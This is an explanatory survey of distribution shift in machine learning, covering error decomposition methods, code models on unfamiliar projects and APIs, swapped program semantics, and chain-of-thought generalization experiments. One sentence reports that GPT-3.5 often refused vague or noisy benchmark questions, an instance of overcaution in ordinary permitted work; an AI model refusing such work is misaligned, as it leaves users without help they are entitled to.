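Automatic detectors miss some kinds of unfamiliar input, so they can't reliably replace knowledge of the training data. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested such detectors on pairs of a program and a comment describing it. When trained without examples of unusual pairs, several detectors recognised pairs from another domain, but only the paper's own detector also recognised comments attached to the wrong program. None detected comments with shuffled words or programs with bugs.

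### The mix of inputs and the errors within each slice

Evaluators who have divided the inputs into slices can work out how much of a rise in errors comes from a change in the mix of slices and how much from a change within them. The overall error rate is the average of the slices' error rates, weighted by each slice's share of the inputs. In this made-up example, counting questions become four times as common.

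| Slice | Share before | Error rate before | Share after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting questions | 10% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Other questions | 90% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| All questions | 100% | 24% | 100% | 39% |

The overall error rate rises by 15 points. Changing only the mix would raise it from 24% to 36%, which attributes 12 points to the mix and the remaining 3 to changes within the slices. Changing only the error rates within the slices would raise it to 28.5%, which attributes 4.5 points to those changes and the remaining 10.5 to the mix. The two calculations differ because a higher error rate on other questions raises the overall rate more while those questions are still 90% of the total.

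Averaging the two avoids having to choose an order. It is equivalent to these formulas, each summed over the slices:

mix effect = Σ (share after − share before) × (average of the two error rates)

within-slice effect = Σ (error rate after − error rate before) × (average of the two shares).

The mix effect is 0.3 × 60% − 0.3 × 22.5% = 11.25 points, and the within-slice effect is 5% × 0.75 = 3.75 points, so the mix accounts for three-quarters of the rise. The main problem is that the model was already bad at counting, but someone who saw only the totals might look for a recent fault in the model.

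A within-slice effect shows only that something not captured by the slices has changed, which need not be a concept shift. Suppose the other questions are either short, with an error rate of 10%, or long, with an error rate of 30%. If long questions go from half of this slice to three-quarters, its error rate rises from 20% to 25%, although neither short nor long questions have become harder. If short and long questions were separate slices, making three slices instead of two, the mix would account for all 15 points.

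### Comparing errors where the data overlap

Dividing the inputs into slices becomes impractical when there are many features, because few examples will share the same values on all of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a more general method, Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It also handles any inputs that occur only in the new data, for which there are no earlier errors to compare.

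Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the new data. R_P(*x*) is the model's average error on input *x* if the right answers follow P, and R_Q(*x*) is its average error if they follow Q. DISDE compares the two on a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both data sets. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the frequencies of *x* in the two sets, its frequency in S is proportional to

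*p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

The rise in errors from P to Q then splits into three terms, where E_S means the average over S:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] is large if difficult inputs from the training data have become more common.
2. E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] is large if the model now makes more errors on the same inputs, which points to a concept shift.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the training data.

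In the earlier example, counting questions make up 18% of the shared distribution. The average error on that distribution is 27.3% with the old error rates and 31.4% with the new ones, so the three terms are 3.3, 4.1 and 7.6 points. The first and third terms measure the effect of the mix and add up to 10.9 points, compared with 11.25 in the simpler calculation. Neither figure is more correct, because the split depends on which mix one uses to measure the change within slices. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable definitions of S led to much the same conclusions.

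No sample from S is available, so DISDE reweights the examples from the two data sets. It trains a classifier to estimate which set an input came from. If the sets are equally large, each training example gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the new data, and each new example gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the training data. In the example, a counting question has a probability of 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of coming from the new data, and any other question has a probability of 40%. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct set get almost no weight.

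Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job. They created three shifts with known causes. The table shows how many percentage points of lost accuracy DISDE assigned to each term, with standard errors of at most 1.3 points.

| Training data → new data | Difficult inputs more common | More errors on the same inputs | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
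| West Virginia → Maryland, education not recorded | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25 → everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25 → everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the first case, people in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so two people with the same recorded features can have different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE attributed most of the loss to this change, and adding education to the features raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Recording education removed most of the apparent concept shift, as recording length did for the other questions in the worked example.

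The remedies for the two age shifts also worked. When the training data had no one over 25, collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the data included older people but too many young ones, giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues took the first term's rise to 2.03 as a sign that reweighting might be enough. But the third term was still more than twice as large, and they generally recommend collecting new data when that term is large. They acknowledge that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary. DISDE is therefore more useful for distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in the answers than for choosing between collecting new data and making better use of old data.

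Whether lost accuracy is attributed to covariate shift or concept shift depends on how the inputs are described. Cai and colleagues tested networks that identify land use from satellite images on images from later years and a different mix of regions. They described each image by the features that the network computed just before its final answer. With ordinary training, nearly all of the 7.4 points of lost accuracy came from a change in how often these features occurred (covariate shift). With DANN, a training method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart, the loss was still 7.0 points, but only 1.7 of them came from covariate shift. The other 5.3 came from a change in the relation between features and answers (concept shift), even though the images and their right answers were the same as before.

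DISDE needs correct answers for some of the new data. It also needs an error measure that averages over examples, so it can't use F1. Most importantly, the two data sets must overlap. If no input could have come from both, there is no shared distribution and the method does not apply. When these conditions hold, the same split can describe quantities other than errors. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies it to the average responses of consumer panels simulated by language models.

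### When the data hardly overlap

Overlap is a serious problem for text, since two sets of questions may share no sentences. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which also assumes overlap, suggests describing texts by short embeddings or a few interpretable concepts. Using too few features can make a change in the mix look like a concept shift, but with too many, a classifier can tell the two data sets apart, leaving no overlapping examples to compare.

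Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that without overlap, the usual definition of concept shift has no definite value. If an input never occurs in the training data, those data don't determine its right answer, so the new answer can't be compared with an old one. Chen and Xia instead compare nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another by moving inputs the shortest total distance, with a small adjustment that makes the solution unique. This pairs each training input *x* mostly with new inputs *x*′ that are close to it. They define concept shift as the average distance between the right answers to *x* and *x*′ over these pairs.

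This definition works without overlap, but the result depends on which inputs count as close. For example, "The food was good" and "The food was not good" may have similar embeddings, although their correct labels are opposite. Pairing them would register as a concept shift even if neither sentence's correct label had changed.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, uses two classifiers to tell two data sets apart, one from the inputs alone and the other from the inputs and the right answers together. If the answers help, the relation between inputs and answers must differ between the sets. Oda proves that the resulting measure is zero under a pure covariate shift, however severe. If every input has a single right answer, the measure is proportional to the share of inputs for which the right answer differs between the two sets. It therefore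 shows how much the answers have changed, but not how many errors a particular model makes as a result.

A split of the average error rate can also hide a problem in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. This small difference could come from a steep fall in accuracy for patients with one disease. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, with separate tests for changes in the inputs and in the answers. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in only a few features could explain the fall. SHIFT changes the mix first and the answers second, which in the worked example would attribute 12 points to the mix and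 3 to the answers.

Developers often get the right answers late or not at all, so they may have to judge a shift from the inputs alone. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that a change in the population and a fault in the software that computes the features can change the recorded inputs in the same way. If the average age of customers suddenly drops, the customers may be younger, or a program may be filling in missing ages with zero. Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known answers to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally made both estimates more accurate.

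### Code from unfamiliar projects

Language models of code are a good test case because programs come with a record of their project and organisation, and because programmers constantly write new software. The studies below measure drops in performance without splitting them into terms, so only the design of each experiment can show what kind of shift caused the drop.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested models on JavaScript functions from folders, projects and organisations that did not occur in the training part of their data set. The models either summarised a function in words or wrote a function from a description. The researchers gave them worked examples, either from the same folder, project or organisation as the test questions or from elsewhere. They fine-tuned CodeT5 (700 million parameters) on 32 examples and put up to eight in the prompt for Codex (more than 100 billion parameters).

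The table shows BLEU scores for summaries and CodeBLEU scores for code. BLEU compares the word sequences in the output with those in a reference text, and CodeBLEU is a version adapted to programs. Higher scores are better for both.

| Task and model | Source of the examples | New folder | New project | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CodeT5 | elsewhere | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Summaries, CodeT5 | same | 18.3 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
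| Summaries, Codex | elsewhere | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Summaries, Codex | same | 20.3 | 19.0 | 20.7 |
| Code, CodeT5 | elsewhere | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Code, CodeT5 | same | 16.1 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Code, Codex | elsewhere | 16.8 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| Code, Codex | same | 25.7 | 24.6 | 23.9 |

Both conditions use the same test questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gaps. For summaries, examples from the same domain as the test code roughly tripled the score. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with unfamiliar code.

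A concept shift could explain much of the gap equally well. The reference summary of a function is the comment its programmers wrote, and comment style differs between projects. One project may use a single short sentence and another a list of inputs and outputs, so the same function would have different "right" summaries. Eight examples are enough to show Codex the preferred style, though hardly enough to teach it an unfamiliar code base. If style differences are the main reason for the gap, the low scores are a poor measure of how well Codex understands the code. Having people judge whether the summaries are accurate, regardless of style, would help separate the two explanations.

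The size of the gap also varies little with how far the test code is from the training data. For Codex's summaries, the gap is 14.0 points for a new organisation and 13.2 points for a new folder. The test covered only eight organisations, 15 projects and ten folders, too few to detect small differences.

Examples from the right place raised the summary scores of the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by only one to three points. Arakelyan and colleagues found that it often refused to answer vague or noisy questions. Each refusal counted as a score of zero, so its low scores are partly due to these refusals.

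### Code that uses unfamiliar functions

Weyssow and colleagues kept certain APIs, which are sets of ready-made functions that programmers can call, out of their models' pretraining data. They collected 10 million Java methods (short units of a program) and removed the 147,245 that used these APIs, which belonged to five domains, including security, Android and web programming. They pretrained two models on more than nine million of the remaining methods, then tested them on predicting API calls. The models were small, with 110 and 125 million parameters, because pretraining larger ones would have cost too much.

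On methods that used the removed APIs, the GPT-2-based model's scores dropped sharply on all six measures, with BLEU falling by up to 75%. No method in the pretraining data used these APIs, so this is a covariate shift with no overlap in the property of interest. DISDE could not compare the two data sets by API, but it could compare them by a property they share, such as length.

The drop may overstate the effect of unfamiliarity because the scores were measured on different methods. Calls to security or Android functions may be harder to predict even for a model that has seen them. To isolate the effect, one could pretrain a second model with these methods included and test both models on the same examples.

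Weyssow and colleagues then trained the models further on the five domains, one after another. With ordinary training, the models got worse at the domains they had learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing some stored examples from earlier domains into each new round greatly reduced this forgetting. A developer who retrains a model to fix errors on new inputs therefore has to keep testing it on the old ones, or they may miss a rise in the error rate there.

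### Familiar code with a new meaning

A clean test of concept shift changes the right answer but not the input. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* by changing what the symbols in a program mean. They gave models a program in a small version of the C language, together with formal rules for running it, and asked for the final value of every variable. In the KeywordSwap condition, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction, "−" meant addition and "<" meant "greater than". In the KeywordObf condition, they replaced operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in ordinary text.

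The table shows the share of short, human-written programs for which each model got every variable right. The rules are written in small-step semantics, a notation that breaks each calculation into its smallest parts.

| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning step by step | 81% | 69% | 3% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
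| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Swapping the meanings of familiar symbols raised the error rate far more than introducing new symbols did. QwQ applied the rules to symbols it had rarely seen with 86% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 7% when the same kind of rules gave familiar symbols new meanings. This supports the paper's conclusion that the models fall back on the meanings they learned in training. A more direct test of that explanation would be to count how many of the wrong answers would have been right under the usual meanings.

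The notation also affects accuracy. QwQ's accuracy was 71% with the same swapped meanings in K semantics, a notation with fewer and larger steps. Even QwQ can therefore often overcome the meanings it learned, and part of the failure comes from how hard the rules are to apply. In a preliminary test, most models matched single rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could at least read both notations.

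Whether this is a concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the program, the right answer has changed, so this is a concept shift and what the model learned is out of date. If the input also includes the rules in the prompt, the combination is new and its right answer has never changed. That makes it a covariate shift, in which the model has all the information it needs but fails to use it.

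Gemini lost hardly any accuracy on short programs but lost more on longer ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues automatically generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. On these, Gemini's accuracy in small-step notation was 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. A program counts as wrong if even one variable is wrong, and Gemini still got an average of 71% of the variables right under swapped meanings. The newest models in the study, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

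To find out where the models go wrong, Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked them to list, in order, the rules needed to run a single statement. Swapping meanings lowered scores by at most 28 points in K semantics and 9 in small-step notation, less than it did for whole programs. For each wrong list, the researchers identified the first rule that differed from the correct list, because this mistake may have caused the later ones. They calculated each rule's error rate by dividing the number of times it was the first mistake by the number of times it occurred in the correct lists.

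Models rarely failed first on rules for declaring a variable or stopping a program. Many models failed on assignments in small-step notation, which has three assignment rules, but few did in K semantics, which has one. The difference was similar for logical operators, which have about ten rules in small-step notation and three in K semantics. Thimmaiah and colleagues had already found in their preliminary test that models tend to confuse neighbouring rules, such as one for simplifying part of an expression and one for computing its value.

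However, the comparison between categories exaggerates this pattern. A category's rate is the highest rate of any rule in it, and the highest of ten rates will usually exceed the highest of three even if all the rules are equally hard. Rare rules make this worse, because a few mistakes are enough to give them a high rate. Dividing all the first mistakes in a category by all the occurrences of its rules would give a fairer comparison.

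## Models trained on a known distribution and tested outside it

Researchers can make certain that a test question is new to a model by writing the training data themselves. They invent a small artificial language, train a new network only on that language, and test the network on inputs that the training data could not have contained.

Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, trained neural networks on sequences generated by random walks through a state diagram in which each arrow carries a symbol. For the tests, they appended a symbol that no arrow out of the current state carried, so the resulting sequence had zero probability in training. The networks' predictions for the next symbol were still fairly regular. A weighted combination of two simple predictions, one from the last symbol alone and one from everything before it, approximated them well.

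### Rotating and shifting letters

More recent experiments of this kind test chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps make models more accurate on mathematics and logic problems, but researchers disagree about whether the model is following a method that would also work on unfamiliar problems or imitating solutions from its training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for imitation in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They hypothesize that success depends on how much the test questions differ from the training data, not on the model's architecture or size.

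The artificial environment DataAlchemy consists of strings of letters and two main operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end. A model asked to rotate and then shift APPL should write the intermediate result NCCY, note that a shift remains, and give the answer CCYN. In the data, arbitrary labels stand for the operations, so a model can learn what the labels mean only from examples.

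The main test changes which pairs of operations occur. The table gives an example of each condition and the share of questions for which both the step and the answer were right.

| Condition | Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
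| One unknown operation | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only unknown operations | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The two scores of 0% were unavoidable because the label for "shift" did not appear in training, and neither a model nor a person could work out the meaning of a label they had never seen. Only the new pair of known operations tests whether the model can reuse what it has learned.

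On the new pair, the model always got the intermediate step right but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it copies the most similar chain from training. In one example, a model that had seen only rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice, which should give HUSP again because each rotation moves every letter 13 places in the alphabet. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then wrote the label for "shift" and answered HFCU. Even the 0.01% is probably a coincidence, because rotating and shifting give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%), such as ANAN.

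The reverse also happened. Models trained on rotate–shift and tested on shift–rotate always wrote the wrong step but always gave the right answer. They still rotated first, but the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with shifting and reversing, whose order does matter, the answers were all wrong too.

The training data explain these results more simply than an inability to reason does. If every training question asks for a rotation and then a shift, a model can ignore the labels and still answer them all correctly. Even with three of the four pairs in training, a rotation always follows a first shift, so the rule "after a shift, rotate" fits the data as well as the intended rule does. The data therefore don't determine what the model should do with the fourth pair, two shifts in a row.

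Further training in which about 0.015% of the data came from the unseen case quickly restored high accuracy. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it amounts to about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues regard the extra training as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar questions. But 70 examples can't supply the answer for each of the more than 450,000 strings, so the model must have learned a general rule from them or already had one that it wasn't applying.

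### Other lengths, other formats, larger models

Models trained on four-letter strings got no questions right with strings of two, three, five or six letters. Asked to rotate and then shift IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, keeping to the four-letter length of its training strings. Models trained only on two-step questions also failed on questions with one or three steps. Results on other lengths improved when the training text was grouped into segments of varying length, which again suggests that the models had treated length as fixed because it did not vary in the original data.

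The format tests changed the question by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of changed symbols rose. These tests overlap with the others because deleting a letter produces a shorter string and deleting an operation produces a one-step question.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on DataAlchemy's data. The table shows how often the whole chain was right.

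| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Unknown operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

They take this as evidence that the findings extend to real language models. However, the fine-tuning used about three million examples of a very narrow kind (24,000 steps of 128 examples). Training that heavy can overwrite earlier abilities, as it did in the code models of Weyssow and colleagues. The results show that narrow training can limit how well even a broadly trained model generalises. One could test how well the original models generalise by explaining the two operations to those models in plain English and asking them to apply both.

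### The bound on test error

To support their hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical limit on the test error. It uses the total variation distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*z*) − Q(*z*)|, summed over all possible examples *z*.

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common. If counting questions go from 10% to 40% of the inputs and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.3.

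Suppose the loss on an example lies between 0 and *B*, and the training sample has *n* examples. According to the theorem, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × TV(P, Q) + *B* × √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

With *B* = 1, zero training error and a very large sample, a distance of 0.3 limits the test error to 60%. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 100%, so the bound is uninformative. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the average of a loss between 0 and *B* can't differ between the two distributions by more than *B* × TV. Even without that factor, the limit is 100% at a distance of 1. The tests with new pairs, unknown operations and other lengths are all at that distance, because none of their questions could occur in training. Since the distance is the same for all of these tests, it can't explain why one is harder than another.

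Zhao and colleagues also define separate scores for how new a task, length or format is, and assume that the distance rises with these scores. They derive that the success rate falls exponentially as a task's score rises, but only by assuming that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, so the derivation cannot confirm that real models fail this way.

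The theorem sets only an upper bound, so it does not show that errors must rise when the data change. A program that applies the operations exactly as defined makes no errors at any distance, and it also satisfies the bound.

The proof also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent random values is likely to be from their true mean. This bound applies to a model chosen before the sample is drawn, but training selects a model because it does well on that sample, so its training error can be far too low.

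The theorem is false as stated for trained models. For example, a model could memorise the answers for 10,000 random six-letter strings and answer wrongly on all others. Its training error is zero, and if the test strings come from the same source, the distance between the training and test distributions is also zero. With *δ* = 5%, the bound then limits the test error to 1.2%, but the model fails on nearly all of the 309 million possible strings. Replacing the training error with the error on fresh examples from the training distribution, or adding a term for the model's flexibility, would make the theorem valid. The experimental results don't depend on the theorem.

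### One data set, several rules

The theorem doesn't establish that the distance between training and test data predicts errors, and in practice it doesn't always do so. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide a clear counterexample. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fits two different rules. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

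| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | training, to accept |
| ((() | no | no | training, to reject |
|)( | yes | no | test only |

All 270 networks were right on at least 99% of new strings of the kinds found in training, but they differed widely on the third kind. Sixty-six accepted every test string of this kind, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all, as the nesting rule requires. Eighteen networks judged these strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have failed on the training data, so these networks applied it only to unfamiliar strings.

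The training and test data were equally far apart for every network, yet the error rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Architecture and chance both made a large difference. Of the 66 networks that followed the counting rule exactly, 61 had a single layer. Some networks that differed only in their initial random weights, or in the order of the training examples, had error rates more than 90 points apart.

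Because of this variation, the data alone can't show which rule a particular network will follow, only that two rules were possible. The error labels also depend on a choice. Li and colleagues count accepting "())(" as a mistake, although the training data doesn't rule it out.

Information from inside the network can narrow the possibilities. Li and colleagues looked for parts of the network whose attention, on ordinary strings, distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a part rejected more than half of the test strings, but 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such part.

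Zhao and colleagues found much less variation when they compared architectures and sizes. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because on several of DataAlchemy's tests the models got nearly every answer wrong, so their scores couldn't differ much.

### Longer chains of familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got much better results on a similar task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply five operations to strings of symbols: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. At each step, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations. The table shows its accuracy on chains of different lengths.

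| Chains in training | Writes steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 and 5 steps | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

In another test, one operation appeared in training only on its own, never in a longer chain. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. If all operations are equally common in the test, about 13% of these chains don't include that operation, far too few to explain the scores.

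Liang and colleagues don't discuss DataAlchemy, and the two experiments differ in several ways, so it isn't certain why one model could combine operations and the other couldn't. The most likely reason is the variety of the training data. Two operations make only four pairs, so leaving out one pair removes a quarter of the possible tasks. Five operations make 125 three-step chains, and a shortcut such as "after a shift, rotate" will fail on many of them. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* supports this explanation, finding that larger data sets and models are enough for networks to handle new combinations if the training data cover enough of the possible tasks. Adding operations to DataAlchemy one at a time would test this.

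Liang and colleagues also prove their own bound. The error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps, plus terms for the model's flexibility and the sample size. The constant depends on how much text the model writes per step, but not on the number of steps. They reason that the final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong. A model could therefore solve chains it has never seen, even at a total variation distance of 1, as long as it has seen similar steps. Whether a problem is out-of-distribution depends on whether one compares whole problems or single steps.

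Unlike the bound by Zhao and colleagues, this one holds for a model chosen using the training sample. It is no more informative about Qwen3-4B, because the flexibility term grows with the number of parameters, and the model has billions of parameters but learned from only a few thousand examples.

The results also give some support to the view that unfamiliar questions are harder. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step chains, which corresponds to 97.2% accuracy per step. At that rate, it would have solved 77% of nine-step chains, but it solved only 22%. Something about long chains makes each step harder, perhaps the list of remaining operations, which never had more than one entry in training. Writing that list down still helps, since average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% in a version where the model no longer recorded the full state at each step.

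### From small models to open conjectures

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post replying to Zhao and colleagues, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to show anything about reasoning. This objection is weaker now that the failures have also appeared in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. Goedecke's stronger objection is that DataAlchemy's tasks only require a model to apply a given list of operations, which is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and noticing when one has failed. Goedecke also points out that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who often reason badly outside their own field.

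Zhao and colleagues trained their models only to reproduce example solutions, whereas developers of current reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that training on example solutions often limits models to kinds of reasoning they have seen, while reinforcement learning makes them significantly better at unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier analyses mostly studied supervised or tightly controlled settings, which don't directly address how later reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning.

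The best evidence on this point comes from experiments that also control the training data. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a network first learned single steps for rewriting strings of symbols, using data from a known distribution. It was then trained only on whether its final answers were right. Afterwards, it solved new problems that the original network rarely solved even with many more attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues likewise conclude in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

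*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% with six. These figures count a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so accuracy on a single attempt would be lower.

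Other experiments showed clearer limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-7B much better at individual mathematical skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had models write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The programs passed 60% to 70% of tests that combined known features in new ways, such as a rotating box that also moves, but almost none that involved a new kind of motion.

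Much larger models have since solved previously unsolved problems. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. No proof existed before, so the training data cannot have contained one. If the mirage claim means that models can't reason correctly about problems absent from their training data, this result refutes it.

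The written steps in chain-of-thought reasoning improve a model's results but don't necessarily reflect what happens inside it, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In DataAlchemy, some right answers came with wrong steps, which don't justify them. The formal proof avoids this problem because a computer checks every step, so the argument is valid however the model arrived at it.

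The model may have succeeded by combining many familiar kinds of argument, as Qwen3-4B combined familiar operations. A weaker form of the claim could therefore still be true, that the model might fail when a problem needs a step unlike any in its training data. A published proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. To test the weaker claim, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a single step and then search the training data for each one. They can do that for strings of four letters, but not yet for a model whose training data are secret and include much of published mathematics.

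## Rare material in the training data as a source of errors

DataAlchemy tested models on material that never occurred in their training data. In ordinary use, the words or facts in a question may occur in a model's pretraining data once or a million times. Several studies have tested the hypothesis that, among equally difficult questions, a model gets more wrong when the words, facts or type of task were rare in its pretraining data. BGMD builds on a similar idea about rare feature values in tables.

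Testing directly whether models make more errors on rare material requires a model with public pretraining data. Researchers count how often a question's key terms occur in the data, either individually or in pairs. They then sort the questions into frequency bands, such as 1 to 10 occurrences, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, and compare the error rates.

The comparison is misleading if the bands differ in difficulty. Small numbers, for example, are both more common in text and easier to multiply than large ones. In this made-up example, a model answers 400 multiplication questions.

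| Questions | Common numbers | Rare numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 160 wrong (10%) | 4 of 40 wrong (10%) |
| Hard | 20 of 40 wrong (50%) | 80 of 160 wrong (50%) |
| All | 36 of 200 wrong (18%) | 84 of 200 wrong (42%) |

The overall error rate is more than twice as high for questions with rare numbers, but only because most of those questions are hard. Among equally difficult questions, the error rate is the same whether or not the numbers are rare.

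### Numbers, facts and ciphers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, and tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on it. They gave the model two worked examples and asked it to multiply numbers up to about 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points.

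Differences in difficulty may explain much of the multiplication gap. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, and the most frequent ones are probably small or round. Comparing numbers of similar size would be fairer. Razeghi and colleagues mention that accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, but one pair is weak evidence. They also found that frequency hardly mattered for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J did this almost perfectly.

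In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated how often facts appear in the training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, since in a manual check of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

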